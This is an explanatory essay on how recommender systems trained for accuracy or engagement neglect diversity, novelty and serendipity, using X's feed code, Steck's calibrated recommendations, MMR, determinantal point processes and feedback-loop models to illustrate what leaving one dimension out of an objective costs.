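# What accuracy-only recommender systems reveal about leaving one dimension out of an objective

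## What recommenders optimise and what they leave out

A recommender system is software that selects which songs, films, products or posts a person sees. For decades, companies have run these systems on objectives that reward correct predictions of clicks, plays or ratings and give no credit for variety or surprise. The fragility of value, a thesis about advanced AI, holds that a powerful optimiser that lacks one dimension of human value could produce a future worth almost nothing. Recommenders are a real case of such an omission, where researchers can examine how large the loss has been, whether it came gradually or suddenly, and whether anyone can reverse it.

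*Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) traces the field of recommender systems to Tapestry, a 1992 email filter that used other readers' opinions, and to GroupLens, which in 1994 began finding like-minded readers automatically and recommending the news items they had rated highly. This technique, called collaborative filtering, treats recommendation as filling in a table. Each row is a user, each column is an item, and most cells are empty, so the system predicts the missing ratings. Amazon was among the first companies to use recommendation at scale, and Netflix, Spotify and YouTube now depend on it.

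### One request, from catalogue to screen

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow a request through a large commercial system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported the release in January 2026, and X's notes in the May version of the code (X, 2026) describe each stage.

The first stage is candidate selection. When a user opens the feed, the system loads their recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. It collects recent posts from those accounts, then searches the rest of the network for more. For the search, one model converts the user's history into a list of numbers (an embedding), another does the same for every post, and the system keeps the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and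 posts the user has already seen.

Scoring comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Among them are liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering, and also blocking or reporting the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

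Final score = Σ weight × P(action)

Welcome actions have positive weights and hostile actions have negative ones. As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25.

Before sorting the posts by score and showing the top ones, the system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The author rule serves the same purpose as re-ranking, a last step that reorders or replaces scored items, often to increase diversity.

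In the scoring stage, X's engineers prevent candidate posts from influencing one another inside the model, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch. They do this so that scores stay consistent and the system can store and reuse them. But variety is a property of a whole list, so a score computed for one post at a time cannot measure it. Castells and Jannach make the same point about the traditional formulation of the recommendation problem, in which a utility function f(user, item) assigns a number to each item separately. To assess a list as a whole, the function would have to take the list as its input.

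X's feed is therefore not entirely accuracy-only. The learned part predicts actions, and a separate rule then makes some allowance for variety. But the rule covers only variety of authors, so it would not affect posts by twenty different people about the same football match.

### Accuracy, engagement and what people want

An accuracy objective is a training or ranking goal that rewards only correct predictions of what a user will click, play, buy or rate highly. The oldest form penalises the gap between predicted and actual ratings, usually through the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap. Later versions score the recommended list instead of the predicted ratings, using measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of recommended items that are relevant to the user, and recall is the share of relevant items that appear in the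 list.

Researchers usually compute these figures offline. They take a log of past behaviour, hide perhaps a fifth of it, train the system on the rest and check whether it can predict the hidden part. The procedure is inexpensive and repeatable, but the hidden items are things that users found without the recommender under test, so a system gets the best possible score by suggesting what people were going to choose anyway. If it suggests something that a user never came across but would have loved, the suggestion counts as a mistake.

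Engagement is measured use of a platform, such as clicks, plays, watch time or days active, and an engagement objective is a goal of increasing it. Accuracy and engagement objectives are easy to confuse because platforms combine them. A model that correctly predicts that a user will ignore a post is accurate, but the platform gains nothing from showing the post. In X's system, the transformer's task is to estimate each probability accurately, and the weights turn those estimates into an engagement objective by setting how much a reply is worth relative to a like. Changing the weights changes the feed even if the predictions stay just as accurate.

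Neither objective is the same as what people want. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a grocery shop that recommends bananas. Nearly everyone buys bananas, so the recommendation is highly accurate but useless. Behavioural data are also ambiguous, since a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, on a standard scale of 19 values, and compared the answers with the posts in each person's feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with the user's values than if they agreed with them. Epstein's explanation is that people react to what provokes them, and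 the ranking treats the reaction as interest. The study concerns values rather than variety, and a questionnaire is an imperfect measure of what people care about, but the result is direct evidence that engagement and considered preference can differ on a large platform.

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable objective that a system optimises in place of the real goal. An omitted dimension is something that matters to people but does not appear in the proxy. Omitted dimensions do not necessarily shrink. If users click more on a varied feed, the objective may capture some of the benefit of variety through those clicks. How much it captures is an empirical question, and studying it requires a way to measure the omitted dimension.

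### Measures of diversity, novelty and serendipity

Diversity is variety within a set of items, while novelty is how unfamiliar an item is to a user, or how rarely people consume it. Castells and Jannach illustrate the difference with two songs. Almost everybody has heard Enya's "Orinoco Flow" and AC/DC's "Highway to Hell", so neither is novel, but together they make a very diverse list. Two obscure songs that are nearly identical would be novel but not diverse. An item is serendipitous if it is both unexpected and liked.

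The most common measure of diversity in a list is the average distance between its items:

D = [2 / n(n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of items, d(i, j) is the distance between two of them, and the sum counts each pair once. Suppose a list has two rock songs and one jazz song, and the distance is 0 within a genre and 1 between genres. The three pairs then have distances 0, 1 and 1, so D = 0.67. Ziegler and colleagues used an opposite measure, intra-list similarity, which adds up the similarities between the items, so a high value means a monotonous list.

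Two other measures look only at shares. Entropy over categories is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of plays that goes to category i. Someone who plays a single genre has an entropy of 0 bits, and someone who divides their time evenly among four genres has 2 bits. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, is the sum of the squared shares:

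HHI = Σ sᵢ²

The HHI equals 1 when all consumption goes to one item and 1/n when it spreads evenly over n items, so a higher HHI means less diversity. Subtracting the HHI from 1 gives the Gini-Simpson index. *Link Fraction Mixed Membership Reveals Community Diversity in Aggregated Social Networks* (2026) applies this index to groups of people, where it is the probability that two members drawn at random belong to different communities. For a listener, it is the probability that two plays drawn at random are of different songs.

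Entropy and the HHI don't account for how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two imaginary listeners in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. One plays "Let It Be" and "Blackbird" by the Beatles and "Imagine" by John Lennon, ten times each. The other plays one song each by Slayer, Enya and Miles Davis, also ten times each. Both listeners divide their plays equally among three songs, so they get the same entropy and the same HHI, although the second listener's taste is clearly broader.

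Anderson and colleagues used the generalist-specialist score instead, a measure that Waller and Anderson had proposed in 2019. Each song becomes a point in a 40-dimensional space, placed by a model trained on 850 million playlists so that songs which often share a playlist lie close together. The user's centre μ is the average of the songs they play, weighted by the number of plays wⱼ, and the score is the average cosine similarity between each song sⱼ and that centre:

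GS = (1 / Σ wⱼ) × Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A score near 1 therefore indicates a specialist, whose songs are close together, and a lower score indicates a generalist, so diversity falls as the score rises. The score also depends on the playlists used to compute it, because two songs count as similar when listeners put them together, regardless of how they sound.

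For novelty, the usual measure comes from information theory. Lü and colleagues (2012), in *Recommender Systems*, start from the chance that a randomly chosen user has already collected an item and convert it into self-information:

I(i) = log₂(M / kᵢ)

where M is the number of users and kᵢ the number who have the item. A song that half of all users know carries 1 bit, and one that a single user in a thousand knows carries about 10. Averaged over a list, this shows how far the recommender reaches into the less popular part of the catalogue. It measures rarity in the population, though, and an item can be rare in general and perfectly familiar to the person who receives it.

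Serendipity needs two ingredients, which *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) combines by multiplication:

Serendipity(i) = unexpectedness(i) × relevance(i)

Unexpectedness is commonly measured as the distance between an item and a set of expected items, such as the user's own history. Relevance can be as simple as 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not. Because the two are multiplied, a high value for one can't make up for the absence of the other. A random item the user doesn't like scores zero, however unexpected it is. "Yesterday" recommended to a Beatles fan is fully relevant but scores close to zero because the fan would expect it.

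Researchers agree less on these definitions than a reader might assume from the formulas. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) cites a study by Kotkov and colleagues that examined eight definitions of serendipity and found no consensus. In *SPADE*, Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) argue that existing measures produce false positives because they use either an item's similarity to the user's history or its popularity, but not both. A worldwide hit can count as a surprise because it is missing from one person's history, and a predictable item can score well because few other people know it. Their own measure plots every item by both properties and rewards relevant items that are far from both popular items and the user's history. In one of their examples, a viewer of dramas, crime films and thrillers also watched *Retroactive*, a little-known science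 fiction film from 1997, although science fiction made up only 9% of that viewer's history.

Whether a study finds a loss can thus depend on the measure it uses. If a recommender moves a listener from three Beatles songs to three songs by Beatles imitators, entropy over songs stays the same, novelty rises, and the generalist-specialist score barely changes.

### Individual, aggregate and between users

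A measure also has to specify which users it describes. Individual diversity is the variety among the items that one user sees or consumes. Aggregate diversity is how evenly all users' combined consumption spreads over the catalogue. User similarity is how much different users' consumption overlaps, and a rise in it is the homogenisation of users. Lü and colleagues measure the lack of overlap by the Hamming distance, which for two lists of equal length is the proportion of items they do not share.

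These quantities can move in opposite directions. For example, a music service might have three users and six songs, of which A and B are rock, C and D are jazz, and E and F are folk. Each user makes six plays. At first the service shows everyone the same chart, and each user plays the best-known song of each genre, A, C and E, twice each. The service then introduces personalised recommendations. The first user now plays A and B three times each, the second does the same with C and D, and the third with E and F.

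Each person's listening has narrowed from three songs to two and from three genres to one, and the average distance between their songs has fallen from 1 to 0. If each genre is a vector at right angles to the others, their generalist-specialist score has risen from 0.58 to its maximum of 1. Listening across the whole service has become more varied. B, D and F, which nobody used to play, now get as many plays as the old hits, and all six songs have an equal share. The table also includes a third possibility, in which the service steers everyone to the two rock songs.

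| Pattern | Each user's entropy over songs | Aggregate entropy over songs | Each user's HHI | Aggregate HHI | Songs in common between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays A, C and E | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.33 | 0.33 | All |
| Each user plays one genre | 1.00 bit | 2.58 bits | 0.50 | 0.17 | None |
| Everyone plays A and B | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.50 | 0.50 | All |

Individual diversity is identical in the second and third rows, but the second row has the most even market of the three and the third has the most concentrated. Someone reporting from the artists' side would welcome the second pattern because three songs found an audience, but each listener has lost two genres. Moving from the second row to the first raises individual diversity, lowers aggregate diversity and makes users more alike.

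When all users make the same number of plays, aggregate entropy exactly equals the average individual entropy plus a term for how much users differ from one another (in information theory, the mutual information between user and song). In the second row that is 1.00 + 1.58 = 2.58, and in the other two rows the extra term is zero. So a recommender can lower individual diversity and still raise aggregate diversity, provided that it increases the differences between users by more than it reduces the average user's diversity. When plays are counted by genre instead of by song, aggregate entropy stays at 1.58 bits after personalisation is introduced, because the genres had equal shares before and after.

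In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) make a similar distinction using the spread of genres along a line. Intra-user diversity is the average variance within each person's consumption, and inter-user diversity is the variance between people's average tastes. They divide inter-user by intra-user diversity to measure the filter bubble effect, in which people with different preferences each consume only what suits them. They argue that earlier studies assumed a direct trade-off between filter bubbles and homogenisation because those studies did not measure the two kinds of diversity separately. They also insist on measuring what people consume as well as what the system recommends, since someone who is given a varied list may play only its first song.

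Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found that the terminology was fragmented and the findings were often inconsistent. They sort diversity outcomes by whether a study measured them for individuals, for items or for the whole system, and they warn that a fall in diversity across the system does not always imply a rise in concentration. For the comparison with the fragility thesis, this means that accuracy-only recommenders leave out several dimensions rather than one, and one of these may improve while another declines.

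### The early case against accuracy alone

Researchers noticed the problem early. In their 2004 review, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues included attributes of predictions other than quality among the things to evaluate. A year later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that several people had argued that accuracy "does not tell the whole story", but that nobody had produced evidence from actual user satisfaction, which they set out to supply.

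The researchers started from a familiar annoyance with repetitive recommendations. A customer who had bought many novels by Hermann Hesse might find that Amazon's top five recommendations were all by Hesse. Each suggestion was sensible because the customer liked Hesse, but the list as a whole was poor because the same customer also read historical novels and travel books. One of the researchers was recommended only books by Robert Heinlein, and another complained that all of his recommendations were for books by Tolkien.

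They took data from BookCrossing, a community of readers who exchange books, and produced lists of ten books with two standard kinds of collaborative filtering. User-based filtering finds people with similar tastes, and item-based filtering finds books that the same people rate alike. They then re-ranked the lists to mix in dissimilar books, using a setting that ran from 0 (the original order) to 0.9 (almost entirely dissimilarity). In the offline tests, precision and recall, the standard measures of quality at the time, fell as the setting rose.

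In an online survey, 2,125 members each saw one list, rated its books and then rated the list as a whole. Ratings of individual books generally fell with diversification, as the offline tests had predicted. But overall satisfaction with the item-based lists rose, peaked at a diversification setting of 0.4, and by 0.9 had dropped below the level of the unaltered lists. At settings up to 0.4, no more than three of the ten books had changed on average. The researchers found no measurable effect on satisfaction with the user-based lists.

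A regression on the survey answers showed that readers' satisfaction depended both on how much they liked the individual books and on how well the list covered their range of interests. The effects were modest. Average satisfaction stayed between 3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, the peak for item-based lists was significant only at the 10% level, and the regression explained about 30% of the variation. The same people also rated the list and its range in one sitting, so a generally favourable impression could have raised both answers. Even so, the study establishes that a list has value that the average rating of its items does not capture, and that a less accurate list can please people more.

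Sean McNee and Joseph Konstan, who had both worked on the survey, stated the conclusion more strongly the next year in *Being accurate is not enough* (2006), written with Riedl. They called the field's narrow focus on accuracy misguided and "even detrimental", because the most accurate recommendations by the standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful ones. They described their arguments as informal.

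Evaluation practice changed slowly. In the preface to a 2012 workshop, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, including researchers at Netflix and LinkedIn, wrote that the error in predicting hidden ratings was still "by far the dominant" way to evaluate a recommender offline, despite a general consensus that it was not enough. Over the next decade, most researchers abandoned rating prediction for measures of ranking quality such as precision and recall. This brought evaluation closer to the lists users receive, but it did not restore the missing dimension, because these measures also score only relevance. A list of ten Hesse novels for a Hesse reader can still get a perfect score.

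## Why ranking by predicted accuracy produces repetitive lists

A recommender can predict a reader's tastes correctly and still return ten Hesse novels, because the repetition comes from the way it turns predictions into a list. Sorting separately scored items and showing the top ones maximises the sum of the scores:

Value of list = score(1) + score(2) + … + score(n)

When a list's score is the sum of its books' individual predicted scores, the tenth near-copy adds as much as the first, even if the reader will open only one book.

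Search engines traditionally rank the same way, sorting documents by their probability of relevance. Under reasonable assumptions, this provably maximizes the expected number of relevant results, and therefore expected precision and recall. In *Less is More*, Chen and Karger (2006) accepted the proof but questioned the goal. Someone who searches for "Trojan horse" may mean the malware or the legend, and one good page is often enough. If the engine fills its first page of results with the likelier meaning, the expected number of relevant results is high, but everyone who meant the other one gets nothing relevant.

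### Seventy romances and thirty action films

Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, described the same problem for films in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). He imagined a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films and is about to receive ten recommendations. Suppose the system knows only these proportions. If it predicts a romance every time, it is right 70% of the time. If it predicts romance in 70% of cases and action in 30%, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The most accurate list therefore has ten romances.

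Real systems use more than genre to predict choices, so Steck then let some films be more popular than others. The chance that the user plays a film is the chance that they choose its genre, multiplied by the chance that they choose that film within the genre. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely a choice as the tenth. But this user is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so the tenth romance is still 2.33 / 2.1 = 1.11 times as likely a choice as the top action film. If the top film in a genre had been 2.5 times as likely a choice as the tenth, an action film would have made the list.

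Better predictions would not solve the problem. Steck points out that even a model that has learned the user's proportions exactly can produce an unbalanced list when the system ranks films by probability. Drawing films at random from the same model would preserve the proportions but reduce accuracy, since unlikely films would sometimes land near the top.

The imbalance also appeared in real data. Steck trained a standard collaborative filter on about 10 million favourable ratings from 140,000 MovieLens users, then examined the 10% of test users whose recommendations least matched their histories. Documentaries made up about 3% of what these people had watched but were almost entirely missing from their top 50 recommendations. This imbalance is present in the first list, before any recommendation has influenced the user, and Steck warned that such lists could gradually narrow a person's interests.

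### What a repetitive list costs the user

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that can be used to quantify the loss. Each evening, the user wants exactly one genre, either romance with probability 0.7 or action with probability 0.3. A film from the wanted genre has a random value that the system cannot predict, while any other film is worth 0. In the version that matches Steck's example, the random value follows an exponential distribution, here with a mean of 1, so most films in the wanted genre are worth less than the average and a few are worth several times as much.

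A romance has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and an action film 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The summed value of ten romances is 10 × 0.7 = 7.0, while that of seven romances and three action films is 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8. Each action film that replaces a romance lowers the total by 0.4, so the best list by this measure has no action films.

But the user has time for one film and picks the best. For a films of the right genre, the expected value of the best is

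E[best of a] = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

The lowest of the a values averages 1/a, the gap between the lowest and the next averages 1/(a − 1), and so on up to a final gap that averages 1. The formula gives 2.929 for ten films, 2.593 for seven and 1.833 for three, so the two lists compare as follows:

Ten romances: 0.7 × 2.929 = 2.05

Seven romances and three action films: 0.7 × 2.593 + 0.3 × 1.833 = 2.37

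The list with the higher summed value is about 13% worse for the person who uses it, and on 30% of evenings nothing on it suits them. The same calculation for other splits shows how the loss shrinks as the list includes more action films.

| Romances / action films | Summed value | Expected value of the best pick | Evenings with no film of the right genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 7.0 | 2.05 | 30% |
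| 9 / 1 | 6.6 | 2.28 | 0% |
| 8 / 2 | 6.2 | 2.35 | 0% |
| 7 / 3 | 5.8 | 2.37 | 0% |
| 6 / 4 | 5.4 | 2.34 | 0% |
| 5 / 5 | 5.0 | 2.28 | 0% |

Replacing one romance with an action film recovers almost three-quarters of the loss, because each additional film in a genre adds less than the one before. A tenth romance raises the expected value of the best romance by only 1/10, which is worth 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the user, while the first action film adds 0.3. With seven romances and three action films, the last film of each genre adds exactly 0.1, so another swap would gain nothing. The best list therefore has the same proportions as the user's history.

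The 13% figure assumes that each of the ten romances has an independent chance of providing a good evening. If they were ten copies of one film, their summed value would still be 7.0, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its parts are correlated. But the best pick would be worth only 0.7, about 70% less than with the mixed list. Real films that are nearly alike fall between these two cases.

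The loss also depends on how many of the ten films the user watches. If they watch only the best two or three, seven romances and three other films is still the best split. If they watch four, the best split is nine and one, and if they watch five or more, it is ten romances.

### How much diversity the better objective produces

Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the system can't tell in advance which items of a type are better, the best long list includes every type when the user consumes only a fixed number of items, but only the most likely type when the user consumes the whole list. Neither objective includes a term for diversity. Diversity appears in the first case because each additional item of the same type adds less, so eventually an item for a different mood adds more.

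The amount of diversity depends on the tail of the distribution of item values, which describes how common exceptionally valuable items are. In a long list, the share that goes to type t is proportional to

pₜ^γ

where pₜ is the probability that the user wants that type, and γ depends on the distribution. When γ is 0, all types get equal shares. When it is 1, the shares match the probabilities, and as it rises further the list approaches a single type. For Steck's user, the formula gives these splits:

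| Value of a film from the right genre | γ | Romance / action share |
|---|---|---|
| Either satisfies or does not, with a fixed chance | 0 | 50% / 50% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.5 | 60% / 40% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% / 30% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2) | 2 | 84% / 16% |
| Heavier-tailed (Pareto, α = 1.5) | 3 | 93% / 7% |

If values have a ceiling, a few romances will probably include one close to it, so adding more helps little. If their distribution has a heavy tail, the next romance always has a reasonable chance of being far better than all the others, so it makes sense to keep adding them.

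Peng and colleagues note that grocery shops devote more space to ice cream than to milk, although more customers want milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, but people are particular about ice cream, so a shop needs many kinds of ice cream to have a good chance of stocking the right one. In the model, the type with the lower success rate gets more of a long list, regardless of how popular it is. Maximizing a summed objective would fill the shop with whichever type had the highest expected sales per item.

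The model greatly simplifies by assuming that users want one type at a time and that every item belongs to one type. Many of its results hold exactly only for very long lists. A summed objective also doesn't always produce a single-type list. If the system can identify the strongest films in each genre, it may run out of good romances and start recommending action films. This would have happened in Steck's example if popularity had fallen more steeply. But when quality declines only moderately, the summed objective still gives the minor genre less than its proportional share.

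### A faulty measure and a separate value

The lists lack diversity partly because the measure of accuracy is badly specified. The list of ten romances fails a user who wants one good film tonight. A designer could correct this without knowing that anyone likes variety, by scoring the list by its best film instead of the sum of all ten.

Chen and Karger had already found this in search. Their algorithm is designed to return at least one relevant document, and it chooses each result as if all those above it were irrelevant. In the film example, if any film of the right genre had a 50% chance of satisfying the user, the algorithm would put romances in the first two places. If both failed, the probability that the user wanted romance would fall from 70% to 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.3) = 37%, so the third film would be an action film. On standard test queries, the algorithm found at least one relevant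 document more often than the usual ranking did, and its results were more diverse, even though diversity was not part of its objective.

This kind of omission is fairly easy to repair, because the missing part follows from what the designer already wanted. A taste for variety itself is harder to account for. Peng and colleagues deliberately leave it out, which strengthens their conclusion that diversity can arise without it. They also caution against reading their results as an argument for uniform lists when people consume everything they are shown.

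Someone who plays a thirty-song playlist listens to every song, not only the best one, so the model would recommend thirty songs from their favourite genre. But if they get bored by the twentieth, each song's value depends on the songs before it, which neither a sum nor a maximum of separate song values can represent. The model also gives no space to a genre the user has never tried if the system estimates a zero probability that they want it, even if they would have come to love it.

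It is unclear how much each part contributes in practice. In the book survey by Ziegler and colleagues, readers preferred lists that covered more of their interests, but they could have done so either because they wanted one good book or because they enjoyed variety for its own sake.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Engineers often keep the item scores and correct the list afterwards by re-ranking. An early method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), comes from Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It builds the list one item at a time, and at each step adds the item with the highest value of

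λ × relevance(i) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity between i and any item already chosen

When λ is 1, MMR ranks by relevance alone, and when λ is 0, it ranks only by dissimilarity. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to survey the subject, then refining the query and raising λ to about 0.7. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task.

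Suppose that romances score 0.7 and action films 0.3, that two films of the same genre have a similarity of 0.8 and two of different genres 0, and that λ is 0.5. The first choice is a romance. A second romance would then score 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 and an action film 0.15, so the action film comes second. After that, both genres carry the same penalty, so romances take all the remaining places. A list of ten ends up with nine romances and one action film, because MMR considers only the most similar film already chosen, and the ninth romance therefore gets the same penalty as the second. If λ is above two-thirds, the list contains no action films.

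MMR began as a rule of thumb, but it turns out to be related to limited consumption. Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, considered a user who needs at least n relevant items and derived the matching weight:

λ = n / (n + 1)

The weight λ should be 0.5 for someone who needs one relevant item and 0.9 for someone who needs nine. The derivation assumes that each document covers only one subtopic, but it gives the designer a reason to choose a particular value.

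### Calibration

Calibration, Steck's own solution, compares the genres in the list with those in the user's history. If p(g) is a genre's share of the history and q(g) its share of the list, the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ p(g) × ln[p(g) / q(g)]

C is 0 when the shares match and rises steeply when the list leaves out a genre that the user watches. To keep it finite when a share is zero, Steck mixes 1% of the history into q. For the 70/30 user, C is 1.13 with ten romances, 0.15 with one action film among the ten, 0.03 with two and 0 with three. The re-ranker then looks for the list that maximises

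(1 − λ) × Σ score(i) − λ × C

Here a higher λ means more correction, the reverse of its effect in MMR. If each action film lowers the summed score by 0.4, the best complete list includes one action film once λ exceeds 0.29, two above 0.77 and three above 0.94. Steck's default λ was 0.99.

On the MovieLens data, a λ of 0.5 reduced the average mismatch in top-ten lists from 0.68 to 0.27, while recall fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. At a λ of 0.99, the mismatch was 0.05 but recall dropped to 0.090. Recall is an offline measure, so it cannot establish whether viewers would have been less happy with the calibrated lists.

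Calibration also differs from diversity. With two genres, the most diverse list is half romance and half action, whatever the user's history. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers on the method, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) note that calibration can even reduce diversity for someone whose past interests were all of one kind. Steck addressed this by blending the user's history with a broader distribution, such as the average of all users, so that unfamiliar genres get some space. Peng and colleagues found that matching the user's proportions is ideal when values are exponentially distributed, but gives too little variety when values have a ceiling and too much when their distribution has a heavy tail.

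Most of the methods in the survey still measure a list's relevance by adding up its item scores. They also choose only from the items the original recommender ranked highest, most commonly the top 100. If those items are all romances, re-ranking can't add an action film to the list.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets of items that gives higher probability to sets whose members are good and unlike one another. It originated in physics as a description of fermions, particles that repel each other. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, express the score of a set as

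Score = (q₁² × q₂² × … × qₙ²) × det(S)

where qᵢ is the quality of item i and S is the table of similarities between the items. For two items with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If both have quality 1, the pair scores 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.99 when s is 0.1. A near-copy would need about 2.3 times the quality of the dissimilar item to make up the difference.

Geometrically, the formula treats each item as an arrow whose length is its quality, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The score of a pair is the squared area of the parallelogram between the two arrows, which approaches zero as they line up. For three items, the score is a squared volume. Three items of quality 1 with pairwise similarities of 0.9 score just 0.028. Adding the second item multiplies the score by 0.19, and adding the third multiplies it by about 0.15. The penalty grows with each similar item,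 whereas in the MMR example it stayed the same.

Finding the highest-scoring set takes too much computation for a large catalogue, so recommenders approximate it. In *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) start with the item that has the longest arrow. They then remove from every other arrow the part that points in a direction already covered, choose the item with the longest remainder, and repeat. This also detects redundancy in an item that combines two earlier choices without being very close to either, which comparing items in pairs can miss. They also added a weight for trading relevance against diversity, and a version that requires variety only among neighbouring items, since people see only a small part of a long list at a time.

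The pass Culture, a French government app that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema and other cultural activities, has tried a DPP in its live recommender. In the system described in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025), the first stage selects 1,000 items from a catalogue of millions and the DPP reduces them to 60. The DPP draws the set at random, with better sets more likely, so a user who refreshes the page gets different suggestions. In a live test, diversity rose and clicks fell. The system calculates similarity from titles and descriptions, so its recommendations can cover many subjects but all be at the same theatre.

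## How retraining on its own results narrows a recommender

Ranking alone was enough to unbalance Steck's film lists. A live recommender also learns from what people do with its lists, so an imbalance in one list can carry over into the next. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a cycle in which the system makes recommendations, collects users' responses, and retrains on them. This cycle is a feedback loop because each version of the system helps produce the next one's training data.

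The responses are an unreliable guide to taste. Suppose a film service shows someone nine romances and one action film. If this person likes both genres equally and plays a fifth of the films they see, they will play 1.8 romances and 0.2 action films on average. The log then contains nine times as many romances as action films, and the whole difference comes from the list. In general,

clicks = exposure × taste

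where exposure is how often the service shows a genre, and taste is how readily the user clicks on it when it appears. If engineers train a system to treat clicks as taste, its own past decisions count as evidence about the user. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this algorithmic confounding.

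Confounding also affects offline tests. Recommenders have an advantage when tested on logs from similar systems, because people mostly chose from what those systems showed them. Chaney and colleagues point out that much of the field's data comes from MovieLens, a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, so collaborative filters will probably score well on that data.

Other people's behaviour can strengthen the loop. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) gives the example of conformity, in which users tend to behave like the majority. This makes the data more lopsided, which further strengthens the majority's influence.

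### A two-genre example

An invented example shows how far the loop can go. A user clicks on 55% of the romances they see and 45% of the action films. The service starts by showing equal numbers of both. If x is romance's share of exposure, its share of clicks is

0.55x / [0.55x + 0.45(1 − x)]

In the next round, the service sets romance's share of exposure equal to this share of clicks. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of romance to action by 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if the service always splits a fifth of its exposure evenly between the genres and lets clicks determine the rest.

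| Round | Romance's share of clicks | The same, with a fifth of exposure always split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 88% | 70% |
| 20 | 98% | 71% |

Without the reserved fifth, a slight preference gradually turns into near-total dominance, with the favored genre's share growing fastest at the beginning. A weaker preference only delays the outcome. With tastes of 0.51 and 0.49, romance would take about 50 rounds to reach 88%.

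The service in this example already shows genres in proportion to past clicks, as Steck's calibration does. But if the clicks came from earlier lists, matching the clicks repeats the imbalance in those lists and adds to it.

The speed of the narrowing depends on how much of its record the service uses. In this example, it uses only the latest round. If it kept a growing history, starting with one evenly split round, romance would make up 60% of that history after ten rounds, and its share would take tens of thousands of rounds to reach 88%.

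The user's taste stays the same throughout, so the narrowing is reversible. If the service returned to an even split for one round, romance would again get 55% of the clicks. The service could also work out the user's taste from its existing log by dividing each genre's share of clicks by its share of exposure. In the tenth round, romance gets 85.9% of exposure and 88.1% of clicks, and the results for the two genres are in the original ratio of 0.55 to 0.45.

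Krauth and colleagues developed a more general correction. Their algorithm estimates how users would respond if the system recommended an item, by adjusting the observed data for the system's own predictions of what users like. They argue that a recommender that uses these causal estimates avoids feedback loops. In the two-genre example, though, the correction fails once a genre has had no exposure, because there are no responses to adjust. It also does not fix the ranking problem that Steck described.

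### Exploration and the floor

Reserving part of the exposure is a form of exploration, which means sometimes showing items other than those the system predicts will do best, usually to learn more about them. In the example, exploration stops the drift, and romance settles at 67% of exposure and 71% of clicks.

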